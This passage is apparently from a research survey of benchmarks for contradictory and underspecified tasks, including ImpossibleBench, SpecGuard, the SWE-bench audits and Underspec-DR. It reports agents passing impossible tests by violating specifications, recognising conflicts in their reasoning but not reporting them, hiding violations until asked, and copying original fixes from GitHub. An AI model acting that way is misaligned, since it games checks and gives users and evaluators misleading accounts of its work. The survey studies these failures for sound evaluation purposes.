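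A better pairwise measure comes from Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*. They subtract the success rate expected if two instructions did not affect each other:

interaction = *P*(A and B) − *P*(A) × *P*(B).

If a model follows instruction A 90% of the time and instruction B 80% of the time, it should follow both 72% of the time if the two instructions don't conflict. An observed rate of 70% shows almost no conflict, even though the model fails 30% of the time. An observed rate of 20% is 0.52 below the expected rate, which shows a strong conflict. Of 231 instruction pairs, 15 were logically impossible to satisfy, such as valid JSON (a strict data format) with Markdown headings. About 12% of the other pairs failed significantly more often than expected. This measure would let a designer separate contradictory instructions from difficult ones, but it doesn't detect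 three-way conflicts.

Such contradictions can be very hard to spot. *VCIFBench* (Xu, Wu and Chang, 2026) tests models on 100 impossible instructions about videos. In 30 of them, three demands conflict and dropping any one makes the instruction possible, while in the other 70, two demands conflict. Ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, received the instructions with no hint of a problem, and they pointed out a problem in only 60 of 1,000 responses. For 65 of the 100 instructions, no model detected the conflict.

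### A good answer to an impossible request

ConInstruct treats a clarifying question as the best response because it leaves the decision to the user. That is right when a wrong choice would have serious consequences. For the email, a model could reasonably write five sentences, say that it has ignored the request for at least 10, and offer a longer version. The user gets a usable draft and can correct the choice in one reply. A benchmark that accepts only questions would penalise this answer. If it checked only the email, it could not distinguish this answer from one that ignored the same request without telling the user.

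Compromising between contradictory instructions is often worse than choosing one. For example, an email of seven sentences satisfies neither demand. Blending two roles can make more sense, since a person can be both supportive and critical, but the answer should still make clear if it leans towards one.

Of the 25 responses in which Xu and colleagues saw a clear preference between conflicting instructions, 23 followed an instruction to include something over an instruction to leave something out. That is a poor default when the prohibition protects someone. In the shellfish allergy example, a good assistant would decline to book the seafood restaurant, explain why, and suggest another place to eat.

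A grader also needs to check whether the model says which requirements conflict, because a remark that "some requirements may conflict" leaves the user to work that out. Xu and colleagues therefore checked separately whether a response identified every requirement involved in the conflict. Of the 60 responses that detected a conflict, 54 identified them all.

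## Instructions that contradict their tests (ImpossibleBench)

In software work, contradictory instructions often come from different places. A person describes what the code should do, but a file of tests (short programs that run the code and check its output) requires something else. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) deliberately creates such contradictions and measures how often agents pass the tests by violating the description.

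### Making a task impossible

Suppose the office manager wants a function, cost(people, price), that multiplies the number of people at lunch by the price per person. ImpossibleBench alters the tests for such a task in two ways.

| Version | What the tests demand |
|---|---|
| Original | cost(10, 5) is 50, and cost(24, 10) is 240 |
| One-off | cost(10, 5) is 50, and cost(24, 10) is 250 |
| Conflicting | cost(10, 5) is 50, and cost(24, 10) is both 240 and 250 |

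A correct function returns 240 for 24 people at £10 each, so it fails both altered versions. Code that passes the one-off version overcharges that group, and no function that always gives the same answer for the same input can pass the conflicting version. In both cases, the right response is to write the correct function, leave the test failing and tell the manager why.

Claude Sonnet 4 made both kinds of change to the tests for 103 hard programming puzzles from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and hundreds of tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For SWE-bench, the researchers ran each altered test on the known correct fix and on the untouched code, and dropped the change if either passed. That left 349 tasks in each version. LiveCodeBench has no standard solutions, so the researchers did not check its altered tests.

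The check misses changes that break the test file, because a broken file fails whatever the code does. An agent that obeys the ban on editing tests can't pass such a task, so any broken files left among the 349 would make the published SWE-bench pass rates too low.

### Pass rates, instructions and a way to stop

Zhong and colleagues call the pass rate on these tasks the "cheating rate", and the ideal score is zero. In the main experiments, they told agents to stop if they found a flawed test, not to fit their code to it, and never to edit the tests. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. The setups also differed, since agents had tools and a whole codebase for SWE-bench but only submitted code as text for the puzzles.

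The next table shows how the instructions changed pass rates on conflicting tasks.

| Model and task set | Looser instructions | Strict instructions | Strict, with a way to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, puzzles | Over 85% | 1% | – |
| o3, puzzles | Over 85% | 33% | – |
| GPT-5, SWE-bench | 66% | 54% | 9% |
| o3, SWE-bench | – | 49% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, SWE-bench | 55% | 50% | Much smaller drop |

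The loosest instructions for the puzzles told models to follow the specification and pass all the tests. An impossible test makes these instructions contradictory, and a model that passes has followed only the second. But another version left out the instruction to pass the tests, and both models still passed over 85% of the tasks, giving priority to the tests without being told to.

The last column matters for designing tests of this kind. In the main experiments, agents had instructions to stop but no way to do so. After each failed submission, they received a list of failing tests and another turn, up to ten submissions in all. In the later experiment, an agent could submit a phrase that asked for human intervention and ended the run. The 54% for GPT-5 therefore partly reflects a set-up that gave agents no way to stop and report a problem. The option to stop did relatively little harm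 to performance on the original tasks.

Hiding the tests from agents cut the pass rate to almost zero. Hiding them may suit a company that wants reliable code, but it also prevents the agent from seeing the conflict and reporting it.

All these models date from 2025. The opening figure of *SpecGuard*, an October 2026 paper discussed below, gives a rate of 81% for GPT-5.6 Sol on altered SWE-bench tasks, without explaining how it was measured. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a related test in which models faced difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Staying within an authorised target is different from reporting a faulty test, so this result doesn't show how GPT-6 Astra would do on ImpossibleBench.

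### Whether models report the conflict

A low pass rate is weak evidence of honesty. ImpossibleBench gives the same score to an agent that explains the faulty test, one that gives up without comment, and one that can't write the code. GPT-4.1 passed so few conflicting SWE-bench tasks that Zhong and colleagues had only 13 passes from two set-ups to analyse. The model may have followed the instructions better than GPT-5, or may just have been worse at programming.

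Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, also looked at what agents reported to the user. They wrote 20 very easy Python tasks, such as checking for palindromes, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the description. They ran each model 120 times. Two LLM judges read the agents' final reports, and the last column counts the reports that both judges rated as explaining the conflict clearly.

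| Model | Passed, or edited the tests | Explained the conflict clearly in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 29% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 0% |

The two Claude models reported the faulty test in 238 of their 240 runs. In 97% of the runs in the middle column, the agent's reasoning recognised the conflict, but only 30% of the final reports explained it clearly. Because the recognition and the report come from the same run, this is better evidence than ConInstruct's that a model can recognise a conflict without reporting it.

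Kimi and Qwen have the same pass rate, but a Kimi user would usually have learned about the bad test and could have corrected it. Scoring only passes would not show that difference.

The Claude result also depends on the test. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) found that Sonnet 5.5 passed 43% of one-off puzzles from ImpossibleBench, which requires violating the instructions. The model never mentioned this unasked, but always admitted it when asked for a final report.

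Ozer and Nti told agents to implement the description and also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed, but didn't say which took priority. When they added that the description takes priority, no model passed in 280 runs, and agents reported the conflict in 279 of them. The researchers attribute this to the stated priority. But they also told agents to leave a contradictory test failing and explain the conflict, and said that reporting it was acceptable, so any of these additions could have made the difference. Because every task contained a conflict, the experiment can't show whether the same text would make models report conflicts that don't exist, as GPT-4o often did in ConInstruct when told to check for conflicts.

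### Why a harder task does not make a harder contradiction

On SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues found that models passed the impossible version of a task more often when the original task was easier. They suggest that harder tasks require more understanding of the codebase, even to take a shortcut.

That explanation has an awkward consequence for the scores. To pass, an agent usually has to get everything else right and then violate the description to satisfy the altered test. If *s* is the chance that it gets everything else right, and *v* the chance that it then gives in to the altered test,

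pass rate = *s* × *v*.

If an agent has an *s* of 0.9 on easy tasks and gives in half the time, its pass rate is 45%. If it has an *s* of 0.3 on hard tasks and gives in 80% of the time, its pass rate is only 24%. The hard tasks would look safer even though the agent was more willing to violate the description, so the finding is no evidence that agents are more honest when the work is hard. The formula leaves out passes that don't require solving the rest of the task.

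It does mean that a benchmark designer can't assume that adding a contradiction to a hard task produces a hard contradictory prompt. If the designer sorted the prompts by how often models respond badly, the hardest base tasks could end up in the easiest tier, because models fail at the programming before the contradiction makes any difference. The difficulty of a contradictory prompt should depend on how hard it is to notice the conflict and respond well. To measure that, the designer should start from tasks that models nearly always solve in their original form, so that *s* is close to 1, and vary the contradiction. Ozer and Nti's programming tasks were about as easy as possible, and they still separated the models completely.

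### Finding conflicts before the agent starts (SpecGuard)

A designer also needs to know that the intended contradictions are real and that the other prompts have none. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) presents a tool that looks for conflicts between a task's description and its tests before any agent attempts the task. One model reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes the intended behaviour as a small program in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A second model translates the tests into Lean. A third connects the program to the translated tests, and Lean checks whether the program contradicts them.

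One SWE-bench task asks for years to be written with four digits, and an altered test expects year 1 to appear as "001". The program written from the description gives "0001". Lean can then certify that no code can satisfy both translations. In symbols,

¬∃*f*: Spec(*f*) ∧ Test(*f*),

which says that there is no implementation *f* that meets both the specification and the test.

The proof covers only the translations, so it doesn't rule out that a model misread the description. One expert who audited 60 certificates judged 52 faithful, two weak and six spurious. In one of the weaker examples, the connecting code reported a conflict without checking what the test required.

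Biyani and Dvijotham ran the tool on 349 SWE-bench tasks with one-off changes and on the originals.

| Model running SpecGuard | Conflicts detected | Certified | Conflicts missed | Inconclusive | False alarms on originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0% | 51.1% | 8.1% | 34.9% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.5% | 47.0% | 4.3% | 25.2% | 3.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.8% | 49.6% | 6.6% | 20.6% | 4.0% |
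| Kimi K3 | 58.5% | 47.9% | 8.6% | 33.0% | 12.0% |

The paper's highest detection rate, 72.8%, and highest certification rate, 51.1%, come from different models. Its comparison with an LLM judge also needs care, because SpecGuard can return "inconclusive", while the judge, a majority vote of five GPT-5.6 Sol verdicts, cleared every task it didn't flag. This is why the judge missed 39.8% of conflicts and SpecGuard, using the same model, missed 8.1%. The judge detected slightly more conflicts (60.2%) than SpecGuard and raised fewer false alarms (2.3%). SpecGuard's advantage is that it reports when its result is inconclusive and gives evidence that a person can check.

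SpecGuard did less well on conflicts that nobody had planted. The researchers searched GitHub, a site where developers share code, for reports of wrong tests from 2026 and confirmed 22 conflicts. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard flagged nine and certified eight of them. It wrongly cleared one and was inconclusive on the other 12. Developers had already noticed all 22, so the sample is weak evidence of how SpecGuard would do on conflicts that are hard for people to spot.

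### Using SpecGuard to check a benchmark

Most of a benchmark's ordinary prompts should have no conflict, so false alarms can outnumber correct flags. Suppose 50 of 1,000 prompts contain an accidental conflict. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, SpecGuard would flag about 29 of those and 57 of the 950 sound prompts, so two thirds of its flags would be wrong. If the designer also reviewed every inconclusive prompt, they would read about 46 of the 50 conflicting prompts and 228 sound ones, which is still far less work than reading all 1,000. Running SpecGuard cost an average of 26 cents per task.

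SpecGuard can do better on contradictions that the designer has planted, because the designer can supply both versions of the test. With both versions, it detected 74% to 89% of conflicts, depending on the model, and certified 58% to 67%.

An inconclusive verdict can also be useful. Biyani and Dvijotham found that 51 of their 349 altered tests concern behaviour that the description never mentions. In one, the request is about stacking matrices, but the altered test requires a wrong result from matrix multiplication, so it doesn't contradict the request. They altered the tests in the same way as Zhong and colleagues, so the claim that any pass on ImpossibleBench violates the written specification is probably false for a similar share of its one-off SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol still certified conflicts in 32% of runs on those 51 tasks, which suggests that it sometimes filled in the missing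 specification, so it is still necessary to read the request when there is a certificate. Such mismatches also occur by accident in ordinary benchmarks, where they can make a task look hard.

### Contradictions without a test

Ordinary users rarely attach a test to a contradictory request. A manager who wants a five-star hotel for £300 has no program that rejects every plan until the planner drops one requirement. ImpossibleBench puts agents under that pressure, so its pass rates shouldn't be read as estimates of how often a chatbot would quietly drop one of two conflicting wishes. Repeated feedback accounts for some of the passes. Allowing several submissions raised the average pass rate across all the models on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%.

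A failing test also makes a conflict easier to notice. An agent can run its code and see which demand it hasn't met, but a chatbot that plans the workshop at a three-star hotel gets no such signal. The high recognition rate in Ozer and Nti's runs is therefore probably an upper limit for ordinary requests.

Some everyday tasks are close to the coding case. For example, a grant form might accept at most 200 words while the funder's guidance asks for at least 500. An agent filling in the form can submit only the short answer, and doing so may well be the best choice. But the applicant needs a note saying that the answer is shorter than the guidance asks for, and a grader that checks only whether the form was accepted would not detect whether the agent wrote one.

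## Hard tasks that proved to be badly specified (SWE-bench)

SWE-bench, for a time the standard measure of how well agents program, accidentally included the kind of faulty tests that Zhong and colleagues created on purpose. Reviewers later found that many of SWE-bench's hardest tasks were hard because the tests checked for something that wasn't in the request. Those tasks had seemed to require the most programming skill.

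The cause is how SWE-bench collected its tasks. It took reports of bugs and missing features from 12 open-source Python projects, paired each report with the code change that had resolved it, and used the tests from that change as the grader. The agent receives the report and the code as it was before the fix, but not the tests. The developers wrote those tests to confirm that one particular fix worked, so they had no reason to allow for others.

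### The review behind SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the first large review, in which 93 Python developers checked 1,699 randomly chosen problems. Three developers separately scored each problem from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the report was and on how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. A score of 0 or 1 meant a minor flaw at most, and a 2 or 3 meant the problem was unfit for use. The worst of the three developers' scores counted.

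The developers flagged 38.3% of the problems for underspecified reports and 61.1% for unfair tests. In one problem, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn noticed that a function ignored its "copy" setting and asked whether they were missing something. The test required a warning that the setting was no longer used, in the exact words that scikit-learn's developers had agreed on while discussing their fix, so an agent that made the setting work would fail.

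OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the 1,699 problems and chose 500 of the rest for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI acknowledges that using the worst of the three reviewers' scores discards some sound problems, but flawed ones can still get through. Suppose 60% of the problems were flawed, each reviewer missed a flaw 40% of the time, and each wrongly rejected a sound problem 10% of the time. If they erred independently, all three would miss 6.4% of the flawed problems (0.4³), or about 65, and about 495 sound ones would pass. Roughly 12% of the problems that passed would be flawed. The real share could be higher, because a flaw that one reviewer overlooks is probably hard for the others to see too.

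The developers also estimated how long each fix would take, assuming the problem had no flaws. Verified has 196 "easy" problems, estimated to take under 15 minutes, and 45 "hard" ones, estimated to take over an hour. GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on Verified. Success also rose among problems with the same time estimate, which suggests the review removed impossible problems as well as hard ones.

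### The problems that o3 kept failing

By early 2026 progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported.

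They found that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow and accepted only one way of writing the fix. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked functions that the description didn't mention. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

A problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, shows how a narrow test works. Pylint also draws diagrams of a program's classes, and a user reported that the diagrams ignored type hints, which are programmers' notes on what kind of value a variable holds. The user wanted each variable's type shown beside its name.

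The developer who fixed this put some of the new code in a function called `get_annotation`. The report doesn't contain that name, but the test file imports the function by name in its opening lines. Suppose an agent writes a fix that draws the diagram correctly but calls its function `read_type_hint`. When the grader loads the test file, Python can't find `get_annotation` and stops with an import error. None of the tests in that file run, so the agent fails before the grader checks any diagram.

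The example of a wide test comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. One code change fixed three separate faults in a function, and its tests covered all three, but the task description covered only the last. Models often fixed that fault and failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% comes to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The audit covered only problems that o3 found difficult, so the 59.4% doesn't estimate the share of flawed problems in all of Verified. The audit also had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that flaws were more common among those problems than among the ones o3 solved.

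### Memory that looks like good guessing

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning still included the parameter, described as "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" (Django versions). The model had evidently learned the project's later history in training.

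Other models had memorized similar details. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models about the benchmark over 15 turns. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a four-line change and quoted the programmer's comment above it word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of a problem's description and fix from its identification number alone.

Remembering a solution in this way raises a model's score as much as working it out. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months. OpenAI shows GPT-5.2's reasoning for only one of them, so the model may have worked out some of the others from the code or guessed correctly. But nobody could infer an arbitrary name like `get_annotation` from the report, so the more arbitrary the hidden requirement, the more likely that a model meeting it has seen the answer.

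Memorization also distorts measurements of how easy a missing detail is to guess. If a designer removes a detail from a public task and agents still supply it in every trial, they may be recalling a solution they have read rather than guessing. They could not do that in a user's private codebase.

### The same trouble in SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. SWE-Bench Pro's prompts include requirements and function names that Deng and colleagues drew partly from the tests. These details should have prevented cases like `get_annotation`.

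OpenAI audited the benchmark's 731 public tasks in July 2026 and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. In one review of these, AI agents investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731). A separate review, with five engineers on each task, found 249 broken (34.1%).

Both reviews had to separate true underspecification from reasonable ambiguity, which a programmer can resolve by studying the project. For example, if every other command in a project reports errors in the same format, an agent can copy that format without being told. The investigating agents therefore had the whole codebase and could run the tests, read nearby code and see how earlier attempts had failed. The engineers formed an opinion from the description, the tests and the original fix before reading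 the automated analysis.

The two reviews agreed on the kind of flaw in 74% of cases. Part of the difference in their totals probably comes from tests that check too little. Engineers named this as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents named it in 4.1%. Such tests make a task easier because they let incomplete work pass. OpenAI's overall estimate of 30% includes these tasks, so it is higher than the share of tasks with hidden requirements.

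Models were passing some of the broken tasks. The best score had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. Even a model that solved every sound task would have to pass at least 56 broken ones to reach that score by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers' count. Weak tests, good guesses and memorised solutions could each explain some of these passes, though OpenAI found less evidence of memorisation than in SWE-bench Verified.

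Some agents also looked up the answers. Dan and colleagues, who repaired the benchmark in October 2026, report that a model with internet access copied the original fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

### What happens when the gap is filled

The repairs show how much difficulty a single missing detail can cause. One task asks for a scanner that lists the applications on a Mac. When the scanner can't read an application's name, it has to use the name of the folder, such as "Sample.app". The hidden test required "Sample", but the instructions never said to remove ".app", and they told agents to keep names exactly as they were. Every configuration that Dan and colleagues had tried before the repair failed this task. After they added a few words about the ".app" ending, all five systems they compared solved it.

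Their rule was to repair the instructions and leave the tests unchanged. When a test checked behaviour, they stated that behaviour in the instructions. They discarded tasks whose tests checked how the original programmer happened to write the code, because stating that requirement would have given away the solution. A second engineer who had not seen the original fix then tried to solve the task from the new instructions, and the repair counted only if that solution passed the tests.

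They repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%). That share is much higher than OpenAI's estimate, but 223 of the 480 needed changes only to the grading files. Of the 731 tasks, 141 (19%) had unstated requirements, and another 15 had instructions that contradicted the tests. On the remaining 642 tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% and GPT-6 Astra 96.9%.

### An independent audit

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, checked both benchmarks from outside the companies that built them. Two LLM judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's description and tests. They had to imagine competent developers who knew the project but had seen neither the tests nor the original fix, and decide whether every correct fix by such developers would pass. A task counted as overspecified only if both judges said no. ("Overspecified" describes the tests. The request is underspecified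 by comparison.)

The judges flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-Bench Pro. They flagged 4% of the Verified tasks known to be sound, and 89% of the known bad tasks from the two benchmarks' histories.

The 4% may understate how often the judges wrongly flag sound but difficult tasks, because Aggarwal and Hu took their sound tasks from those that at least 90% of the top 30 submissions to Verified had solved. As another check on the flags, they had Claude loosen the tests of flagged tasks and regraded 2,186 failed solutions from those 30 submissions, and 61% passed.

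Loosening any test will let some wrong solutions through. When Claude had to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the solutions that had previously failed passed, most of them from five tasks. The higher rate for flagged tests, 61%, supports the flags, but it is an upper limit on the share of failed solutions that the original tests had wrongly rejected.

In one case, a report asked for pylint to stop storing data in a particular folder and follow a standard instead. According to the report, the standard location was `~/.local/share`, but the tests required a different folder, meant for temporary files. None of the 30 submissions passed, but all 30 did when the grader accepted other sensible locations.

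A hidden requirement does less harm when it is easy to guess. The judges flagged four of the supposedly sound tasks because their tests required details such as an exact error message or a fixed list order, yet nearly every top submission passed those tasks. The top 30 submissions also solved an average of 31% of all the flagged tasks, or about 36 each, through some mixture of inference, luck and memorization.

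A prompt can also omit a requirement without affecting the score. *TestJack* (2026) examined DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, and classed 29 of its 113 prompts (25.7%) as underspecified. It counted a requirement as ambiguous if the prompt did not state it and most models that passed the task had ignored it. Since those models passed, the official tests did not check for the requirement. A count of underspecified prompts is therefore different from a count of prompts that omit requirements the tests do check, and only the second kind of omission makes a task look harder than it is.

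### Why the hardest tier fills up with flawed tasks

Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, of which 50 are flawed so badly that almost every attempt fails. Of the other 450, 45 are truly hard and models nearly always fail those too. A designer who sorts the tasks by failure rate and takes the hardest 95 gets both groups:

50 / (50 + 45) = 53%.

Only one task in ten is flawed, but more than half of the hard tier is. In general, if a share *b* of all tasks is flawed and a share *h* of the sound tasks is truly hard, the flawed share of the hard tier is

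*b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*) × *h*).

As models improve, flawed tasks make up a larger share of the tasks left unsolved. If a new model solves 30 of the 45 truly hard tasks, 50 flawed tasks and 15 sound ones remain, so 77% of the unsolved tasks are flawed. More attempts per task don't help much, because an agent that can't know the name `get_annotation` will still fail on its sixty-fourth attempt.

On SWE-bench Verified, Aggarwal and Hu flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 submissions had solved, and 5% of those that at least 90% of the submissions had solved. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) had earlier found a similar pattern. They inspected 40 tasks that the five leading submissions at the time had all failed and judged 14 (35%) invalid, compared with their estimate of only 5% to 10% for the whole benchmark.

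Brand and Denain's 35% is well below the 59.4% in OpenAI's audit, although no leading system had solved their tasks and o3 had sometimes solved some of OpenAI's. The two groups must have applied different standards or checked with different amounts of care. Estimates of how many hard tasks are flawed therefore depend on who checks them, even when everyone agrees that flaws are concentrated among the hard tasks.

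Sorting tasks by the reviewers' time estimates instead of failure rates doesn't avoid the problem, even though the reviewers were supposed to ignore flaws when estimating. The table compares the flags with those estimates, and the last two columns give average success among the top 30 submissions.

| Estimated time to fix | Tasks | Flagged | Success on flagged tasks | Success on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
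| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 13% | 41% | 93% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 25% | 32% | 85% |
| Over 1 hour | 45 | 58% | 16% | 68% |

One likely reason is that harder tasks need longer fixes. Brand and Denain found that the quickest fixes changed an average of five lines of code, while one-to-four-hour fixes changed 50. A longer fix involves more choices that the issue report leaves open, which gives the tests more of those choices to check.

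Across all tasks, flagged and unflagged, average success falls from about 86% on the quickest tasks to 38% on the slowest, a drop of 48 points. Among unflagged tasks alone, the drop is 25 points, so removing the flagged tasks eliminates about half of the apparent difference between easy and hard tasks.

Dan and colleagues used failure rates and expert checks to choose a hard set for their repaired benchmark. They started with 54 tasks that at least two of five model families had failed, and experts rejected three. A later review led to edits in the instructions of 39 of the remaining 51, even though the tasks had already been through several rounds of repair. Scores on the set range from 52.9% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 98.0% for Opus 5. Every task has been solved by at least one system, so the set is much less likely to contain impossible tasks, though some could still depend on a hidden detail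 that strong models happen to guess.

### How far the filters protect LHAW and HiL-Bench

*LHAW* and HiL-Bench took their software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro before these repairs. If a task already had an accidental gap, it would be hard to tell whether an agent failed because of that gap or the one the designers introduced.

*LHAW* has the stricter filter. Scale's team kept only tasks with at least three tests that a correct fix must turn from failing to passing, which reduced the 731 tasks to 417. They then kept only those whose full version GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each solved at least once in three attempts, which left 100.

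Suppose a task has a hidden requirement that a model guesses correctly 20% of the time. A model that makes no other mistakes has a 49% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. If the three models guess independently, the chance that all three do so is 0.49³, or about 12%. If the chance of a correct guess is 5%, only 0.3% of such tasks pass the filter. The filter should therefore have removed nearly all tasks with arbitrary hidden requirements.

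The main weakness is that models may have memorized the fixes. Three models that have learned the same fix from the same public code will all pass, so their successes are not independent. A model that has memorized the fix might also solve the altered version despite the missing information, and the pipeline would then classify the gap as benign. The filter also lets through tasks whose tests check too little, because incomplete solutions easily pass those tests.

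The HiL-Bench filters depend more on the human reviewers. Trinh and colleagues started with tasks that top models could solve about 85% of the time when given full information, and checked that the original fix passed every test. That check can't reveal a hidden requirement, because the original fix for the pylint diagrams also passes its tests.

An accidental gap in the specification would help a task meet the 5% limit on success without questions. The protection against such gaps is the rule about success with every answer supplied. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 84.7% of the finished software tasks under that condition, so at most 23 of the 150 can be impossible. The two GPT models and Claude Opus 4.6 solved between 67% and 69%, but the scores don't show how many of their failures came from hidden requirements.

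Remaining accidental gaps also affect the scores for asking questions. HiL-Bench counts a question about a gap that the annotators didn't write as irrelevant, which lowers the agent's precision. In LHAW, the simulated user answers such a question by telling the agent to use its best judgment. Neither benchmark gives the agent credit for asking, although a careful programmer would do the same.

Checking for this would be fairly cheap, since Aggarwal and Hu's judges cost $94 to run on both full benchmarks and the extra validation tasks. Anyone reusing the altered tasks could look up which originals the judges flagged, or which ones Dan and colleagues had to repair, and see whether the results change without those tasks.

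## Research questions with details left out (Underspec-DR)

Wen and colleagues released Underspec-DR in October 2026 to test deep research agents, which search the web and the scientific literature over many steps and then write a long report with citations. No program can check such a report the way tests check code, so a designer has to decide what a good answer to a vague question would contain. Underspec-DR takes that standard from the full version of the question.

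### Gaps taken from real researchers

Three junior researchers in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science spent two weeks asking an agent called DR Tulu questions from their own work. When an answer fell short, they rewrote the question and tried again until the answer satisfied them. This produced 203 pairs of first and final queries, and in 176 of them the final query included information missing from the first.

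| Kind of gap | What the final query added | Share of the 176 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A time, place, population or field | 45% |
| Terminology | A precise technical term or name | 37% |
| Preferences | Criteria, comparisons or a format for the answer | 33% |

About a fifth of the first queries lacked more than one kind of detail. The researchers shared only conversations where the first answer disappointed them, so these proportions describe failed queries rather than research queries in general. They may also have learned some of the added details from the first answer. For example, someone who didn't yet know the name of a fungus couldn't have included it in the first query or supplied it if an agent had asked.

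GPT-5.4 mini then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing benchmarks: ResearchQA, ScholarQA-Bench and DeepResearch Bench. It deleted scope and preferences and replaced technical terms with generic words. Two of the paper's authors each checked half of the 1,922 altered versions. They revised 6% to make them read more naturally and 8% to obscure the technical terms properly.

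To test whether the altered queries looked human, the team applied the same rewriting to the researchers' final queries. It paired each of the 486 results with the matching first query and asked GPT-4o which of the two a machine had written. GPT-4o was right 58% of the time in one run and 54% in another. The paper calls this slightly better than guessing, but if the 486 pairs are independent, random guesses would reach 58% less than once in a thousand times. The rewriting therefore probably makes queries slightly distinguishable from human ones. The test also used only the researchers' queries, so it doesn't show that the altered benchmark questions, which began as polished exam-style prose, resemble what a person would type.

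### Marking answers against the full query

Each agent answers both the full query *q* and an altered version *q*ᵣ. Gemini 3.1 Pro marks both answers by the standard for *q*, and the effect of the gap is the average of

*S*(answer to *q*ᵣ; *q*) − *S*(answer to *q*; *q*),

where *S* is a score from 0 to 1. ResearchQA and ScholarQA-Bench have a separate rubric for each question, while DeepResearch Bench uses general criteria and a reference answer. Four of DR Tulu's answers show how the scoring works.

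| Full query | Change | Score on full → altered query |
|---|---|---|
| Inhaled tranexamic acid for bleeding after a tonsillectomy | No mention of the operation | 0.83 → 0.42 |
| Methotrexate for moderate-to-severe atopic dermatitis | No mention of severity | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| How temperature affects the trapping nets of *Duddingtonia flagrans* | "a fungus" | 0.75 → 0.25 |
| Treating zeolite with sodium hydroxide to purify biogas | "a mineral adsorbent" and "a base" | 0.59 → 0.84 |

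In the first example, the agent wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood, a sensible reading of a question about tranexamic acid and bleeding. A lung specialist might have found the report excellent. The score measures how well the answer fits the original need, so a good report for a different reader can score as low as a bad report. The biogas answer improved when the query became vaguer, which suggests that scores for single answers also vary a good deal by chance.

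Marking answers to a vague query without any context would not be better. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Contextualized Evaluations* that this is ill-posed, because judges fall back on arbitrary preferences. Giving judges an invented context, such as the asker's expertise or budget, raised agreement among LLM judges by 3 to 10 percentage points and sometimes changed which of two models won. They also tried the arrangement that Underspec-DR uses, where the judge sees context that the answering model never had, but they used it to find out which users a model's default answers suit. Underspec-DR could adapt that idea by marking each answer against several plausible full versions of the altered query. This would help separate answers based on a wrong guess about the user, which would score well on one version, from poor answers, which would score badly on all of them.

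### What each kind of gap cost

The agents were DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch (a similar system from Alibaba) and GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's tools. Each altered-query column in the table covers only the questions that contained the relevant kind of detail, so small differences from the full-query column mean little.

| Benchmark and agent | Full query | No preferences | No scope | Generic terms | Fully underspecified |
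|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ResearchQA** | | | | | |
| DR Tulu | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Tongyi | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| **ScholarQA-Bench** | | | | | |
| DR Tulu | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
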